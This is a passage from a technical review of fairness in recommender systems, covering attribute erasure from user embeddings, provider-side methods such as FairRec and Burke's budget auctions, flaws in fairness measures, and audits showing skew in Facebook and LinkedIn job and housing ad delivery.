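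Even this can miss patterns that a linear classifier cannot use. Suppose one number in the embedding is −1 for half of the women, +1 for the other half and 0 for every man. Ranking users by that number puts a random woman above a random man half the time, an AUC of 0.5, but squaring it identifies everyone's sex. Kernelised projection handles such cases by first adding many nonlinear functions of the original numbers to the embedding, so that a linear classifier can detect nonlinear patterns too.

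### How much erasure hides, and at what cost

Li and colleagues let users choose which attributes the recommender must ignore, much as Kamishima's group had let them choose one. Li's group aims for counterfactual fairness, meaning that a user would have the same chance of getting any given list if, say, their sex had been different and everything not caused by sex had stayed the same. A user's history partly results from their sex, so the system has to filter sex out of the embedding it computes from that history.

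One version of the method trains a separate filter for every combination of attributes, so three attributes need seven filters and ten would need 1,023. The other version trains one filter per attribute and averages the outputs when a user selects several. With separate filters and a standard recommender, removing sex from MovieLens embeddings lowered the ranking score from 0.496 to 0.478. Removing sex, age and occupation together lowered it to 0.457, a loss of about 8 per cent.

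The experiment simulated users' choices by selecting each attribute at random with a probability of one half during training. The results therefore indicate that a recommender can carry out such choices, but not which choices real people would make, or whether they would trust a site with the personal data that the filters need.

Ganhör and colleagues removed only sex. *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders* (Escobedo, Ganhör and colleagues, 2024) added a second adversary to the same system to remove age as well. The table gives the results for sex. Ranking quality is measured by NDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant items are nearer the top of the list. Scores can be compared only within a row, because the experiments prepared and tested their data differently.

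| Experiment | Data | Guess of sex, before and after | Ranking quality, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | MovieLens | AUC 0.787 → 0.535 | 0.496 → 0.478 |
| Ganhör and colleagues | MovieLens | balanced accuracy 0.707 → 0.572 | 0.621 → 0.593 |
| Ganhör and colleagues | Music listening | balanced accuracy 0.717 → 0.609 | 0.211 → 0.206 |
| Escobedo and colleagues | MovieLens | balanced accuracy 0.698 → 0.571 | 0.627 → 0.612 |
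| Escobedo and colleagues | Music listening | balanced accuracy 0.670 → 0.528 | 0.475 → 0.459 |

In every row, the attacker performs much closer to chance after erasure, and ranking quality falls by only 2 to 5 per cent. That drop may overstate how much erasure hurts ranking, because Ganhör and colleagues picked the version of their model that hid sex best, which usually came at the end of training, when the recommender had begun to overfit. An ordinary model trained for just as long scored 0.591 on MovieLens and 0.206 on music, about the same as the model with erasure.

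Erasing one attribute does little to hide another. When Escobedo and colleagues removed only age from the MovieLens embeddings, the attacker still guessed users' sex with a balanced accuracy of 69 per cent. Removing both attributes raised the average error in guessing a MovieLens user's age from roughly 9 years to 10. On the music data the error stayed at about 5 years, perhaps because listening habits were only weakly related to the age users reported.

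### Taste that disappears with the attribute

Completely erasing a protected attribute also removes legitimate information that overlaps with it. If a user asks a film site to ignore age, and most of the students on the site are young, erasing age also erases much of the information about whether the user is a student. Zhu, Zhang and Yang (2024), in *Adaptive Fair Representation Learning for Personalized Fairness in Recommendations via Information Alignment*, identify this as a reason earlier methods lose accuracy.

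Their alternative splits the user embedding into parts. One part holds information about sex, another about age and another about occupation, and a fourth holds the user's tastes that are unrelated to these attributes. The system leaves out the parts for the attributes a user has named and combines the rest. This also avoids training a filter for every combination of attributes.

In a test on MovieLens, using a recommender that takes the order of a user's choices into account, the ranking score was 0.571 without any correction, 0.481 after removing sex with filters like those of Li and colleagues, and 0.557 with the new method. The new method also hid sex better, with an AUC of 0.554 against 0.637 for the filters.

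Much of the accuracy lost through erasure therefore seems avoidable, but the claim that keeping the overlap does not reduce fairness is hard to accept. Islam and colleagues found that 97 per cent of the MovieLens users who listed their occupation as homemaker were women. An embedding that keeps all the information about occupation must therefore keep some about sex, just as an address kept some about race in the lending example. With the new method, a user can get recommendations that do not use sex directly but still depend on an occupation closely tied to it. Many users would probably be happy with that for films, but on a job board it could reproduce the pattern that the operator wanted to remove.

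### Adjustable fairness, guessed attributes and language models

Most of these systems fix the strength of erasure during training, so an operator who later wants more or less of it has to retrain the system. Chen, Chen and Zhao (2026) train five levels of erasure at once in *Post-Training Fairness Control*. All levels share one description of the user, and each adds a small network. Training penalizes a stricter level whenever it makes an individual user easier to identify. The operator can then choose a level while the system is running.

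On MovieLens, moving from the loosest level to the strictest reduced the measured difference between men's and women's top-ten items by 30 per cent (from 0.271 to 0.189) and ranking quality by 5 per cent (from 0.202 to 0.191). This difference measure tests the recommendations directly, whereas an attacker's accuracy tests only the embedding. The measure is also a form of statistical parity for each item, so a low value is desirable only if men and women should get the same films.

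Xin and colleagues fill in missing labels by having language models guess each user's sex from the user's history, with each model playing a different persona, such as an anthropologist or a sociologist. Their system estimates how often each persona errs, corrects the guesses, and uses them in place of real labels to separate the embedding into a part that reflects sex and a part that does not. For a standard recommender on MovieLens, this lowered the AUC for predicting sex from 0.716 to 0.597, while ranking quality fell only from 0.231 to 0.230. On Last.fm, the AUC fell only from 0.673 to 0.631, and ranking quality fell by a tenth.

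The method lets a site avoid asking for personal data, but it infers what users chose not to disclose. Xin and colleagues say it would be useful on completely anonymous platforms. Users of those platforms also have the most reason to object, and Ekstrand and colleagues' warning about guessing gender from names applies at least as strongly to guessing it from films.

Recommenders built on language models need a different kind of erasure, because the user's history enters as text in a prompt. Cui, Wang and Ning (2026), in *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters*, use a small Llama model that reads which films someone has watched and picks the next one from 100 candidates. To erase the protected attribute, they apply kernelised projection to the list of numbers the model uses to summarise the whole prompt. The projection is calculated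 from a formula, so it needs no adversary and leaves the original model unchanged.

Before the correction, the model picked the right film 58.0 per cent of the time, and an attacker's AUC for predicting users' sex was 21.9 points above chance. Projection reduced the attacker's advantage to 0.9 points, but the model then picked the right film only 39.7 per cent of the time, a far larger drop in accuracy than in any of the earlier experiments.

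Cui and colleagues recover most of the lost accuracy with adapters, small trainable additions that restore useful information after the projection. With adapters, the model was right 56.1 per cent of the time even after sex, age and occupation were all removed, and the attackers averaged only 0.17 points above chance. The repair worked less well on a small insurance dataset, where the full method put the right product first 57 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for an older adversarial method.

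### Did women get better recommendations?

The ranking scores reported above are averages over all users, so they do not show whether erasure improved recommendations for the people it is supposed to help. Women make up 28 per cent of MovieLens users. In the experiment by Ganhör and colleagues, the average fell from 0.621 to 0.593. If men's scores had not changed, women's scores would have fallen by about 0.10, but the loss might equally have fallen on the men.

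Chen et al. and Xin et al. also measure how evenly relevant recommendations are spread between the sexes. This comes closer to the question, but the gap between the sexes can shrink because one group's recommendations get worse.

Islam and colleagues built a system that learns users' tastes from films or Facebook likes, removes the direction that separates women from men, and then recommends careers or college subjects. It also applies a penalty for recommending a career at different rates to women and men. They used Yao and Huang's absolute unfairness measure to compare the system's errors for women and men. On MovieLens, the difference in error fell from 0.022 to 0.009, and ranking quality hardly changed. Among the Facebook users, women made up 27 per cent of those studying computer science but 48 per cent of those for whom the system ranked it first.

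Like Yao and Huang, they object to parity where taste is legitimately connected with the protected attribute, so they erase the attribute when recommending careers but not films. However, their accuracy score counts a recommendation as correct if it matches the career or subject the person already has. If a woman became a nurse because people steered her away from engineering, recommending engineering to her counts as an error.

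The clearest test of a practical benefit is the one by Rus and colleagues, who looked at pay. They used an adversary to remove sex from résumés and vacancies, then matched 10,000 résumés to the most similar of 23,501 vacancies:

| | Women's matched jobs, € per hour | Men's matched jobs, € per hour | Estimated yearly gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 25.28 | 26.09 | €1,680 |
| Gendered words replaced | 25.19 | 26.14 | €1,900 |
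| Adversarial erasure | 27.06 | 27.15 | €180 |

The remaining gap of €180 is small enough to be due to chance. Women's average rose by €1.78 an hour, so the gap did not close at the men's expense. Burke wanted operators to name and measure outcomes like this.

Men's matched jobs also paid €1.06 an hour more after erasure, although nobody's qualifications had changed. This suggests that the new matches were less specific to people's line of work. A classifier using the original résumés identified 37 per cent of the industries job seekers had said they were interested in, but only 21 per cent after erasure. The gap between the median woman and the median man also widened slightly, from 22 to 33 cents, so the improvement in the average must come from changes elsewhere in the pay range. The experiment did not test whether the women wanted these jobs or could have got them.

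After the correction, an attacker could still easily predict sex, with an AUC of 0.82, but the average pay gap had nearly vanished. How well an attacker can predict the protected attribute is therefore a poor measure of whether an unequal outcome has gone away.

### Why a failed guess does not prove independence

Li and colleagues prove that adversarial training makes the two groups' embeddings identically distributed, which would guarantee recommendation independence by the data-processing argument. The proof assumes that both networks are powerful enough and that the adversary reaches its best possible performance during training, but real training stops well short of this.

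In an experiment by Ganhör and colleagues on MovieLens, strong erasure pushed the adversary's balanced accuracy close to the chance level of 50 per cent, but a newly trained attacker still reached 57 per cent. New attackers outperformed the adversary at every erasure strength tested. The encoder had learned to defeat the adversary it was trained against without removing all the information about the protected attribute.

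If no network could do better than 57.2 per cent at predicting gender from the erased profiles, the bound from *Provably Fair Representations* would guarantee that the rates at which any film is recommended to men and women differ by at most about 14 percentage points (2 × 0.572 − 1 = 0.144). Before erasure, the limit was at least 41 points.

Later tests have produced less favourable figures. Li and colleagues used attackers with the same design as their adversaries and reported an AUC of 0.539 for sex with one standard recommender. Zhu and colleagues ran the same kind of filter with the same type of recommender, also on MovieLens, and got 0.655. They prepared the data differently, so this isn't a strict replication, but a near-chance result in one set-up evidently does not carry over to another. A more convincing test would use several attackers of different designs, including some more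 powerful than the adversary, and report the AUC of the most successful one.

### When the history brings the attribute back

Erasing a protected attribute from a user's embedding no longer guarantees that the recommender lacks that information if it also uses other data about the user. Suppose a film service removes sex from its user embeddings, then gives a language model a prompt containing a user's embedding and the titles of the last 50 films that person watched. The model can infer the user's sex from the titles, however thoroughly it was erased from the embedding.

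Cui and colleagues avoid the simplest form of this problem by projecting the summary of the whole prompt, after the model has read the history. They still list their method's strong dependence on users' histories as a limitation. They recheck for leakage only during training. A projection that hides sex in current users' histories may work less well when new films arrive and different titles become popular with men and women.

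Leaving the history out of the prompt isn't a solution either. Cui and colleagues tested prompts that contained only a user's identification number and the candidate films. Before correction, an attacker's AUC for sex was 29.8 points above chance with these prompts and 21.9 points above chance with prompts that included the history. The model had presumably learned to associate each number with that user's tastes when it trained on their past choices.

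Another option is to change the history before giving it to any model. In *Making Alice Appear Like Bob*, Escobedo and colleagues pick out users whose choices are more stereotyped than average, and alter up to a tenth of each one's history by removing items typical of the user's sex, adding items typical of the other, or both. They report that this makes sex harder to infer while recommendations stay about as accurate. A language model given the altered history would have fewer clues to the user's sex, but the versions that add items also list films the user has never seen.

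## Experiments on fairness to providers and to both sides

Removing protected attributes from user profiles does little for providers, the people whose items are recommended. A provider's share of recommendations builds up over thousands of lists, so a platform that wants to treat providers fairly has to track that share across users.

### Waiting for a suitable user

Advertisers can specify which users they want to reach, as in Abdollahpouri and colleagues' example of promoted posts on social media. In ordinary recommendation, the provider has to wait until a suitable user visits. Suppose a minority-owned clinic needs a senior nurse, and only three of the job board's 10,000 visitors this month would suit. If the board fills those three visitors' recommendations with other employers, showing the clinic to everyone else won't help. Burke therefore wants the system to recognise these rare opportunities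 when they come up.

Even when every list has a quota for minority-owned firms, the same few firms can fill the reserved places every time while the rest are never recommended. Researchers therefore distinguish list diversity, the variety within a list, from catalogue coverage, the share of the catalogue that ever gets recommended.

*Personalizing Fairness-aware Re-ranking* (2018) mainly addresses fairness to providers. Its method builds a list one item at a time, giving a bonus to items from provider groups not yet on the list. The bonus is larger for users who are more open to variety. The method improved provider fairness with a slight loss of accuracy, but the bonus depends only on the current list, so the same few providers in a group could benefit every time.

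### Bidding with artificial money

Burke's own proposal borrows from online advertising, where limited budgets help spread places among competing firms. Each provider gets a budget of artificial money for a fixed period. When a user requests recommendations, the system identifies appropriate items, and their providers bid for places. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid.

With a total budget of B, p protected providers and q others, the budgets are

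$$\frac{B}{2p}\ \text{ for each protected provider} \qquad \frac{B}{2q}\ \text{ for each other provider}$$

If B is 1,000, p is 10 and q is 90, each protected provider gets 50 and each of the others gets about 5.6. Burke calls this purchasing parity because both groups have 500 to spend, but each protected provider has nine times the budget of each provider outside the group. If all providers had equal budgets, each would get 10. Burke does not explain why the groups should get equal totals instead of totals in proportion to their size.

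He suggests that a provider's bid should rise with its remaining budget and the quality of the candidate, and fall with the number of opportunities still to come:

$$\text{bid} \propto \frac{\text{remaining budget} \times \text{quality}}{\text{future opportunities}}$$

Bidding this way helps a firm save money for good candidates without having much left over at the end. Suppose a protected firm has 50 to spend, expects 20 opportunities including this one, and rates the candidate at 0.8. It bids 50 × 0.8 / 20 = 2. A firm outside the group has 5.6 to spend, also expects 20 opportunities, and rates the candidate at 0.9, so it bids about 0.25. The protected firm wins and pays the other firm's bid of 0.25.

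If the same two firms met in all 20 auctions with the same ratings, the protected firm would win every time and still have about 32 left in its budget. So giving the groups equal purchasing power doesn't guarantee them equal numbers of places. The result depends on which firms compete for the same candidates, and protected firms that bid against one another would use up their budgets faster.

Burke did not test the scheme. He also suggested that a system could first make its recommendations fair to users and then pass them to the auction, but he acknowledged that the effect of combining the two was an open question. The auction might undo the fairness to users. For example, a job board could equalise the salaries on men's and women's lists, but low-paying firms could then win most of the auctions for places on the women's lists.

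### Changing whose behaviour counts

Burke, Sonboli and Ordonez-Gauger (2018), in *Balanced Neighborhoods for Multi-sided Fairness in Recommendation*, intervene earlier, when the system decides whose past behaviour to learn from. They modify the Sparse Linear Method, or SLIM, which predicts a user's interest in an item from a weighted sum of other users' responses to it:

$$\hat{r}_{ui} = \sum_v w_{uv}\, r_{vi}$$

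Here r_vi is user v's response to item i, and w_uv is how much that user counts in predictions for user u. Most of the weights are zero, and the users with larger weights are u's neighbours. The modified version adds a penalty when protected and other neighbours have unequal total weight, which one can write as

$$\sum_u \Big(\sum_{v\ \text{protected}} w_{uv} \;-\; \sum_{v\ \text{other}} w_{uv}\Big)^2$$

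Suppose women make up 80 per cent of the weight in a female accountant's neighbourhood. Thirty per cent of these women and 60 per cent of her male neighbours clicked on a certain well-paid job. The system predicts an interest of 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36. Weighting women and men equally raises the prediction to 0.45. Her male neighbours' clicks still resemble hers, so the system can keep much of its information about her taste. Unlike attribute erasure, equal weighting doesn't require making her sex impossible to guess.

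For providers, the same idea applies to neighbourhoods of items. On a lending site, for example, a loan from a neglected region may be similar mainly to other loans from that region, which few lenders have funded, so it scores poorly for nearly everyone. Giving more weight to its similarity with loans from popular regions could get it recommended to lenders who have funded only loans from those regions.

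The first version, *Balanced Neighborhoods for Fairness-Aware Collaborative Recommendation* (2017), balanced user neighbourhoods and tested them on one real dataset. It found fairer outcomes for users with minimal loss in ranking quality. The 2018 paper added item neighbourhoods and more data, and found the same for users and providers separately.

How much this shows about fairness to users depends on the measure. *Consumer Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2022), a study that reproduced several fairness methods, describes the measure as a kind of risk ratio. It divides the average number of films of a desired genre recommended to the protected group by the average for everyone else. If women get 1.5 such films and men get 2.5, the ratio is 0.6, and a ratio of 1 counts as perfectly fair. Treating equal averages as fair makes sense if the genre stands in for something everybody wants, like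 a well-paid job. For actual films, it is open to the objection that Yao and Huang raised against parity.

A later paper, *Fair Neighbors*, finds the method slow to train and says that its rigid balancing often makes recommendations less accurate. The paper introduces two replacements. The first calculates all the weights together, which greatly reduces training time. The second limits the number of neighbours in a way that brings out connections between demographic groups, and it is about as fast as the first but more accurate.

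### Guaranteeing a minimum

Patro, Biswas and colleagues (2020), in *FairRec*, treat recommendation as a problem of dividing goods. They first measured how unequally an ordinary recommender distributes exposure when it shows every user the 20 items with the highest predicted relevance. They used two datasets, one of businesses in and around Manhattan from Google Local and one of musicians on Last.fm.

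| Data and source of predicted relevance | Users | Providers | Share of places for the less-exposed half | Maximum guarantee per provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Local, average rating divided by distance | 11,172 | 855 | 32% | 261 |
| Google Local, learned from users' ratings | 11,172 | 855 | 5% | 261 |
| Last.fm, learned from plays | 1,892 | 17,632 | 11% | 2 |

Always recommending the least-exposed providers nearly equalises exposure, but it ignores what users want, and some users lose much more than others. Patro and colleagues also worry that forced equality would discourage businesses from improving. They propose a guaranteed minimum instead, and they compare it to a minimum wage. With m users, k places per user and n providers, the highest minimum that everyone could receive is

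$$\left\lfloor \frac{mk}{n} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. FairRec, the algorithm, works like this:

1. It makes that many copies of each item.
2. The users take turns, in an arbitrary order. At each turn, the system gives the user the most relevant remaining item that is not already on that user's list.
3. This stops when the copies run out or a user has no suitable item left to take.
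4. The system fills any remaining places with each user's best matches, without limiting the number of copies.

Suppose three users each get two recommendations from a set of four cafés, and all of them prefer A to B, B to C and C to D. An ordinary recommender shows everyone A and B. FairRec starts with one copy of each café, since 3 × 2 / 4 rounds down to 1. It gives A to the first user, B to the second and C to the third, then D to the first. The second and third users are each still one recommendation short, so FairRec gives them both A. Café A now appears three times and each of the others once.

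Users may envy one another's lists, but only slightly. FairRec aims for envy-freeness up to one item, which means that for any two users u and w, there is some item p on w's list such that

$$V_u(R_u) \geq V_u(R_w \setminus \{p\})$$

R is a user's list and V_u is its total relevance to user u. If the cafés are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 to everyone, the first user's list is worth 5 and the second user's is worth 7. Taking either café off the second user's list removes the first user's envy. Requiring that removing one item end the envy is fairly strict when lists have 20 places, but it guarantees nothing when they have one, because removing the only item always leaves the list empty.

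The guarantee to providers also has exceptions. Patro and colleagues prove that every provider appears at least once and that at least n − k of the n providers reach the full minimum, where k is the number of places per user. With 20 places per user, at least 835 of the 855 Google Local businesses reach it.

FairRec does not use a protected attribute. If A is white-owned and the other three cafés are minority-owned, A still gets three times the exposure of each of the others. The algorithm ensures that no provider is ignored, which may be what many providers care about most, but it does not remove bias against a protected class.

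### How each side fared

In the experiments, FairRec brought almost every provider up to the guaranteed minimum, while ordinary recommendations left many below it. Total relevance for users stayed close to its maximum, and there was little envy. Recommending random items or the least-exposed ones helped providers about as much but greatly reduced relevance. Providers lost at most about 20 per cent of their previous exposure on average.

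That average understates the losses of the providers that lost exposure, because it counts those that gained as having lost nothing. On Google Local with learned ratings, the better-exposed half of the businesses held 95 per cent of the places before the guarantee. The full guarantee of 261 places per business must cut this to about 50 per cent, because the lists have only 223,440 places in total, or 261.3 per business. Halving the guarantee to 130 would leave about half of the places open to competition.

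The guarantee is much weaker for artists on Last.fm. The data include over nine times as many artists as users, so the most FairRec can guarantee each artist is a place on two users' lists.

The good result for users also calls for caution, because the experiments measured relevance with the system's own predictions. The score is the total predicted relevance of a user's list divided by the best possible total, so ordinary recommendations got a perfect score by definition. If a user's best matches have predicted ratings averaging 4.8 and the replacements average 4.4, the score is 0.92, even if the user would have enjoyed only the original choices.

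*Towards Fair Recommendation in Two-Sided Platforms* (2022) extends these tests. It compares FairRec with a method that adds a bonus for less-exposed providers and one that sets minimum exposure as a constraint. Neither method specifically protects users, and both served them less well and more unevenly than FairRec. The bonus method did not guarantee providers the minimum exposure. The constraint method spread exposure almost as evenly as FairRec but left many providers just below the minimum.

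The paper also varies the guarantee by average customer rating. A five-star business gets the full minimum and a 3.2-star business gets 60 per cent of it. FairRec met all of these guarantees with little loss to users. But if prejudiced customers give minority-owned restaurants lower ratings, this rule will protect those restaurants less.

A modified version called FairRecPlus is designed to reduce the remaining envy. It swaps the partial lists of two users who would each prefer the other's, and does the same for longer cycles of users. It also changes the order of turns to favour users who are worse off. The guarantees stay the same, but the worst-case number of steps grows with the fourth power of the number of users. For Google Local, that is about 3 × 10¹⁷ steps, compared with 2 × 10⁸ for FairRec.

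### When the two goals conflict

Raising the guarantee made exposure more equal but slightly reduced the relevance of users' lists. This loss of relevance should be larger where users want the same things, as Greenwood and colleagues found in their model. In the Google Local data, how much users agree seems to depend partly on the recommender. When relevance depended on distance, the less-exposed half of businesses got 32 per cent of the places in users' lists, because people in different streets have different cafés nearby. When the system learned relevance from ratings, the less-exposed half under that model got only 5 per cent. The 11,172 users had written 25,686 reviews, just over two each, which gave little evidence of individual taste. A better model of users might therefore have removed some of the inequality without any fairness rule.

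The conflict is worse when items are scarce. FairRec's last step lets the system recommend a popular item to any number of users, but a restaurant has a limited number of tables and a job vacancy usually goes to one person. *A Survey on Multisided Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Shafiloo, Stratigi and Stefanidis) describes systems that try to compensate over time by giving priority later to users who missed a scarce item. One of them, EQUALI, uses past allocations to make the result fairer to both users and providers.

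A system that is fair to a provider may still be unfair to that provider's items. Shafiloo and colleagues describe a provider that gets plenty of exposure, all of which goes to its few popular items. This matters when the provider is a record label and the items are songs by different musicians, though it may not matter when the provider is a shop that sells 50 kinds of mug.

### Scores that are undefined or misleading

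Comparing these methods requires a reliable measure of fairness to items. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* examines many of the measures in use and finds that some cannot be computed in certain cases and others are hard to interpret.

Entropy, which the FairRec experiments use to measure how evenly exposure is spread, has the first problem. With s_p for provider p's share of all places, it is

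$$Z = -\sum_p s_p \log_n s_p$$

The formula is undefined for any system that leaves out a provider entirely, because that provider's share is zero and zero has no logarithm. To score such a system, the researcher has to adopt a convention for zero shares. Biega and colleagues' fairness condition divides an item's attention by its relevance, so it is also undefined if no user finds the item relevant.

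Other scores have end points that no recommender can reach, a fault the thesis calls non-realisability. In theory, Z runs from 0, when one provider gets every place, to 1, when all providers get the same number. But one business can't fill every place in a list of 20 different businesses. The most unequal result possible is to show every user the same 20 businesses, and with 855 businesses this gives Z = log₈₅₅ 20, or about 0.44. Someone reading a score of 0.5 might take it to mean halfway to equality, when it is close to the lowest score possible.

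The share of providers that reach the guaranteed minimum can be 100% even when some providers are never recommended. With nine places per user, the Last.fm lists have 17,028 places for 17,632 artists. The guarantee rounds down to zero, so every artist reaches it, including the 604 or more who appear on no list. The thesis calls this fault "always-fair" and counts it among the limitations that cannot be resolved by correcting the measure. The measure can also be too strict, since a provider with 260 places counts as a failure if the minimum is 261. This is why the method with constraints did so badly on it.

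The thesis corrects the formulas where it can and gives guidelines on when to use each measure. It also recommends judging fairness and relevance together. For a given dataset, one can estimate the Pareto frontier and measure how far a recommender is from it. The frontier is the set of results where neither fairness nor relevance can improve without making the other worse. Suppose a system scores 0.60 for relevance and 0.50 for fairness, and the chosen point on the frontier has scores of 0.65 and 0.70. The distance is √(0.05² + 0.20²), or about 0.21, mostly because of the gap in fairness. The distance shows how much improvement is possible, but the choice of a point on the frontier still depends on how much weight each goal deserves.

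### What stored data leave out

Burke warned in 2017 that suitable data would be hard to find, because what each party gains depends on the platform's business. The FairRec experiments use data on businesses' ratings and locations and on artists' play counts, but none on who the owners and artists are or how much they earn, so the experiments cannot show whether minority-owned businesses did better or whether extra exposure brought in customers.

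Researchers sometimes invent the missing information. Abdollahpouri and colleagues describe a simulation that gave every film in the MovieLens data an artificial profit, averaging $2, and moved profitable films up users' lists. If users always chose something from their list, profit per user could rise above $3 with little loss of accuracy. In a second simulation, users had a 10 per cent chance of buying a film with a predicted rating of 5, but only about a 2 per cent chance for a rating of 4. Promoting films with predicted ratings below about 4.5 reduced profit, because too few users bought them. A neglected provider could likewise earn less if a platform promoted its items to users they don't suit.

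Stored data only record how people responded to earlier recommendations, so they cannot show which assumption is right. FairRec also assumes that users pay equal attention to all 20 places in their lists, and it calculates everyone's list at once. Patro and colleagues consider it suitable for mass emails and notifications, and they leave a fully online version for future work.

Even with more realistic data, researchers would still need to explain why a given distribution is fair. Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness in Recommender Systems*, reviewed more than 160 publications and found that most did not make clear what moral claim the work was meant to satisfy. In many papers, for instance, the goal is to give niche films more exposure, but there is no evidence that anyone outside computer science considers the existing distribution unfair.

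Live tests at least show how users respond. Burke and Ragothaman (2022) report on a fairness intervention on Kiva's website and argue that assumptions researchers find convenient, such as that decisions are independent and simultaneous, fit real applications poorly.

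## Audits of advertising systems that ignore protected attributes

Outside researchers can seldom experiment on a live recommender, but anyone can buy adverts on Facebook and see who receives them. Ad delivery is the platform's choice of which users in an advertiser's target audience see an advert. It works much like the job board in earlier sections. The catalogue is every advert aimed at the user, and the platform picks one partly by predicting how that user will respond.

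When the adverts are for jobs, homes or loans, this choice matches people with employers, landlords and lenders. US federal law prohibits discrimination in marketing all three. It is less clear that the law applies to the platform as well as the advertiser, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives internet companies broad immunity for content that others publish on their sites. That immunity may not cover skew that the platform itself creates, so the platform's liability may depend on how much of the skew it causes.

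### How an auction magnifies small differences

An advertiser supplies the text and image, a target audience and a budget. Whenever Facebook has space to show a user an advert, it holds an auction among the adverts aimed at that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that determines the winner:

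$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{quality score}$$

The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. The platform usually sets the bid too, using the advertiser's budget.

Suppose an advertising system bids £0.50 for a warehouse job advert with a quality score of 0.005. It predicts a 4 per cent chance of a click from a man and a 2 per cent chance from a woman with the same work history. The advert's total value is the bid multiplied by the predicted chance of a click, plus the quality score, which comes to 0.025 for him and 0.015 for her. If the best rival advert has a value of 0.020 for both of them, the difference of two percentage points means that he sees the job and she doesn't, because the auction has only one winner.

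Competition can have the same effect when the predictions are equal, as with Dwork and Ilvento's household-goods shop. If both users have a 4 per cent chance of clicking the job advert, its value is 0.025 for each of them. If a cosmetics advert has a value of 0.030 for the woman, the job advert again reaches only the man. An employer with more money could bid £0.70, which would raise the job advert's value to 0.033 and allow it to reach both.

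### Two adverts, one audience

If 60 per cent of the people who see a job advert are men, the platform is not necessarily responsible. The advertiser may have targeted men, more men may have been online that day, or rival advertisers may have outbid the employer for women. To isolate the platform's effect, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, ran adverts in pairs or larger sets at the same time, with the same target audience, budget and bidding strategy, varying only the content. Targeting, time of day and competition therefore affected all the adverts equally. If one advert still reached a larger share of men than another, the cause must have been how the platform handled their content.

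Facebook tells advertisers the sex of the people they reached, but not their race. To estimate race, Ali and colleagues used public voter records from North Carolina, which list each voter's race. They uploaded lists of white voters from one set of areas and Black voters from another, so the location of each delivery indicated the person's race. They could not classify the deliveries outside these areas, which made up about 10 per cent of the total.

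The job adverts covered eleven kinds of job, with five different images for each. In the most extreme case, the adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white. Those for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85 per cent women, and those for taxi companies one that was 75 per cent Black. The audiences for housing adverts differed by race but hardly by sex. An estimated 27 per cent of the audience for luxury rentals was white, compared with 49 per cent for cheap houses to buy.

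The daily budget also affected who saw an advert. Men made up over 55 per cent of the audience for the same advert when the budget was very low and under 45 per cent when it was high. This is consistent with women being more expensive to reach, as in the auction example.

Ali and colleagues tested whether the skew was a response to early clicks. They took pictures likely to appeal mainly to men or to women and made them 98 per cent transparent, so that users saw only a white square. When the adverts targeted all US users, the audience was about 60 per cent men for the invisible "male" pictures and about 45 per cent men for the invisible "female" ones. Users couldn't have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have classified the images and used the result to choose the audience.

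Ali and colleagues call these differences "skew" and do not assume that all of them are wrong. A bodybuilding advert that reaches mostly men is unlikely to break any law. Even for job adverts, their results describe only the ones they ran, and another company's advert for lumber jobs might reach a different audience.

### The same job at two companies

A platform could reply that more men than women are qualified for lumber work. US employment law allows employers to show a preference on the basis of genuine occupational qualifications, so the objection has legal weight. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, dealt with it by pairing two vacancies for the same kind of job at companies or in industries with different proportions of women. They ran each pair three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn, with different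 but equivalent audiences:

| Job | Mostly men | More women | Runs with significant skew, Facebook | Runs with significant skew, LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2% women) | Instacart (over 50%) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19%) | Netflix (35%) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sales associate | Car dealer (17.9%) | Jeweller (62%) | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The Nvidia figure covers all employees and the Netflix figure only technical staff. The sales figures cover the two industries rather than the individual companies. On Facebook, the Domino's advert reached a larger share of men than the Instacart advert, and the Netflix advert reached a larger share of women than the Nvidia one. Someone qualified to deliver groceries is generally qualified to deliver pizza, so qualifications cannot explain the difference.

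The LinkedIn results are less conclusive than they look. LinkedIn does not report the sex of those who see an advert, so Imana and colleagues inferred it from county, using the same trick with voter records. In one run, women accounted for 49 per cent of the 474 classifiable views of the Domino's advert and 54 per cent of the 426 for Instacart. The test statistic is

$$Z = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{s(1-s)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

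where s₁ and s₂ are the two shares of women, s is the share in both samples combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the sample sizes. Ignoring the sign, Z is about 1.6 here, below the 1.96 needed for significance. With samples of this size, the test would miss any gap smaller than about 6.5 percentage points. LinkedIn could therefore have a modest skew, but probably not one as large as Facebook's, where Z was 11 or more for the sales jobs. The one significant LinkedIn result was just above the threshold and went against the pattern in the workforce. Nine independent tests would produce at least one false alarm like this about 37 per cent of the time.

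The platforms in these campaigns were set to find people likely to apply, so an employer who chose that objective might share the blame if the platform found mostly men. Imana and colleagues therefore repeated the Facebook tests with the "reach" objective, under which Facebook tries to show the advert to as many people as possible. The gaps shrank, but at least two of the three runs for every job still had a significant skew. The employer's choice of objective thus seems to account for part of the skew, and Facebook's own system for the rest.

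### What deleting the protected fields achieved

None of these experiments tested whether removing a protected attribute helps, but a lawsuit made such a test possible. Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool took a list of people from an advertiser, such as its existing customers, and found other users who resembled them. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook in 2018 over discrimination in housing adverts, and the company settled in March 2019.

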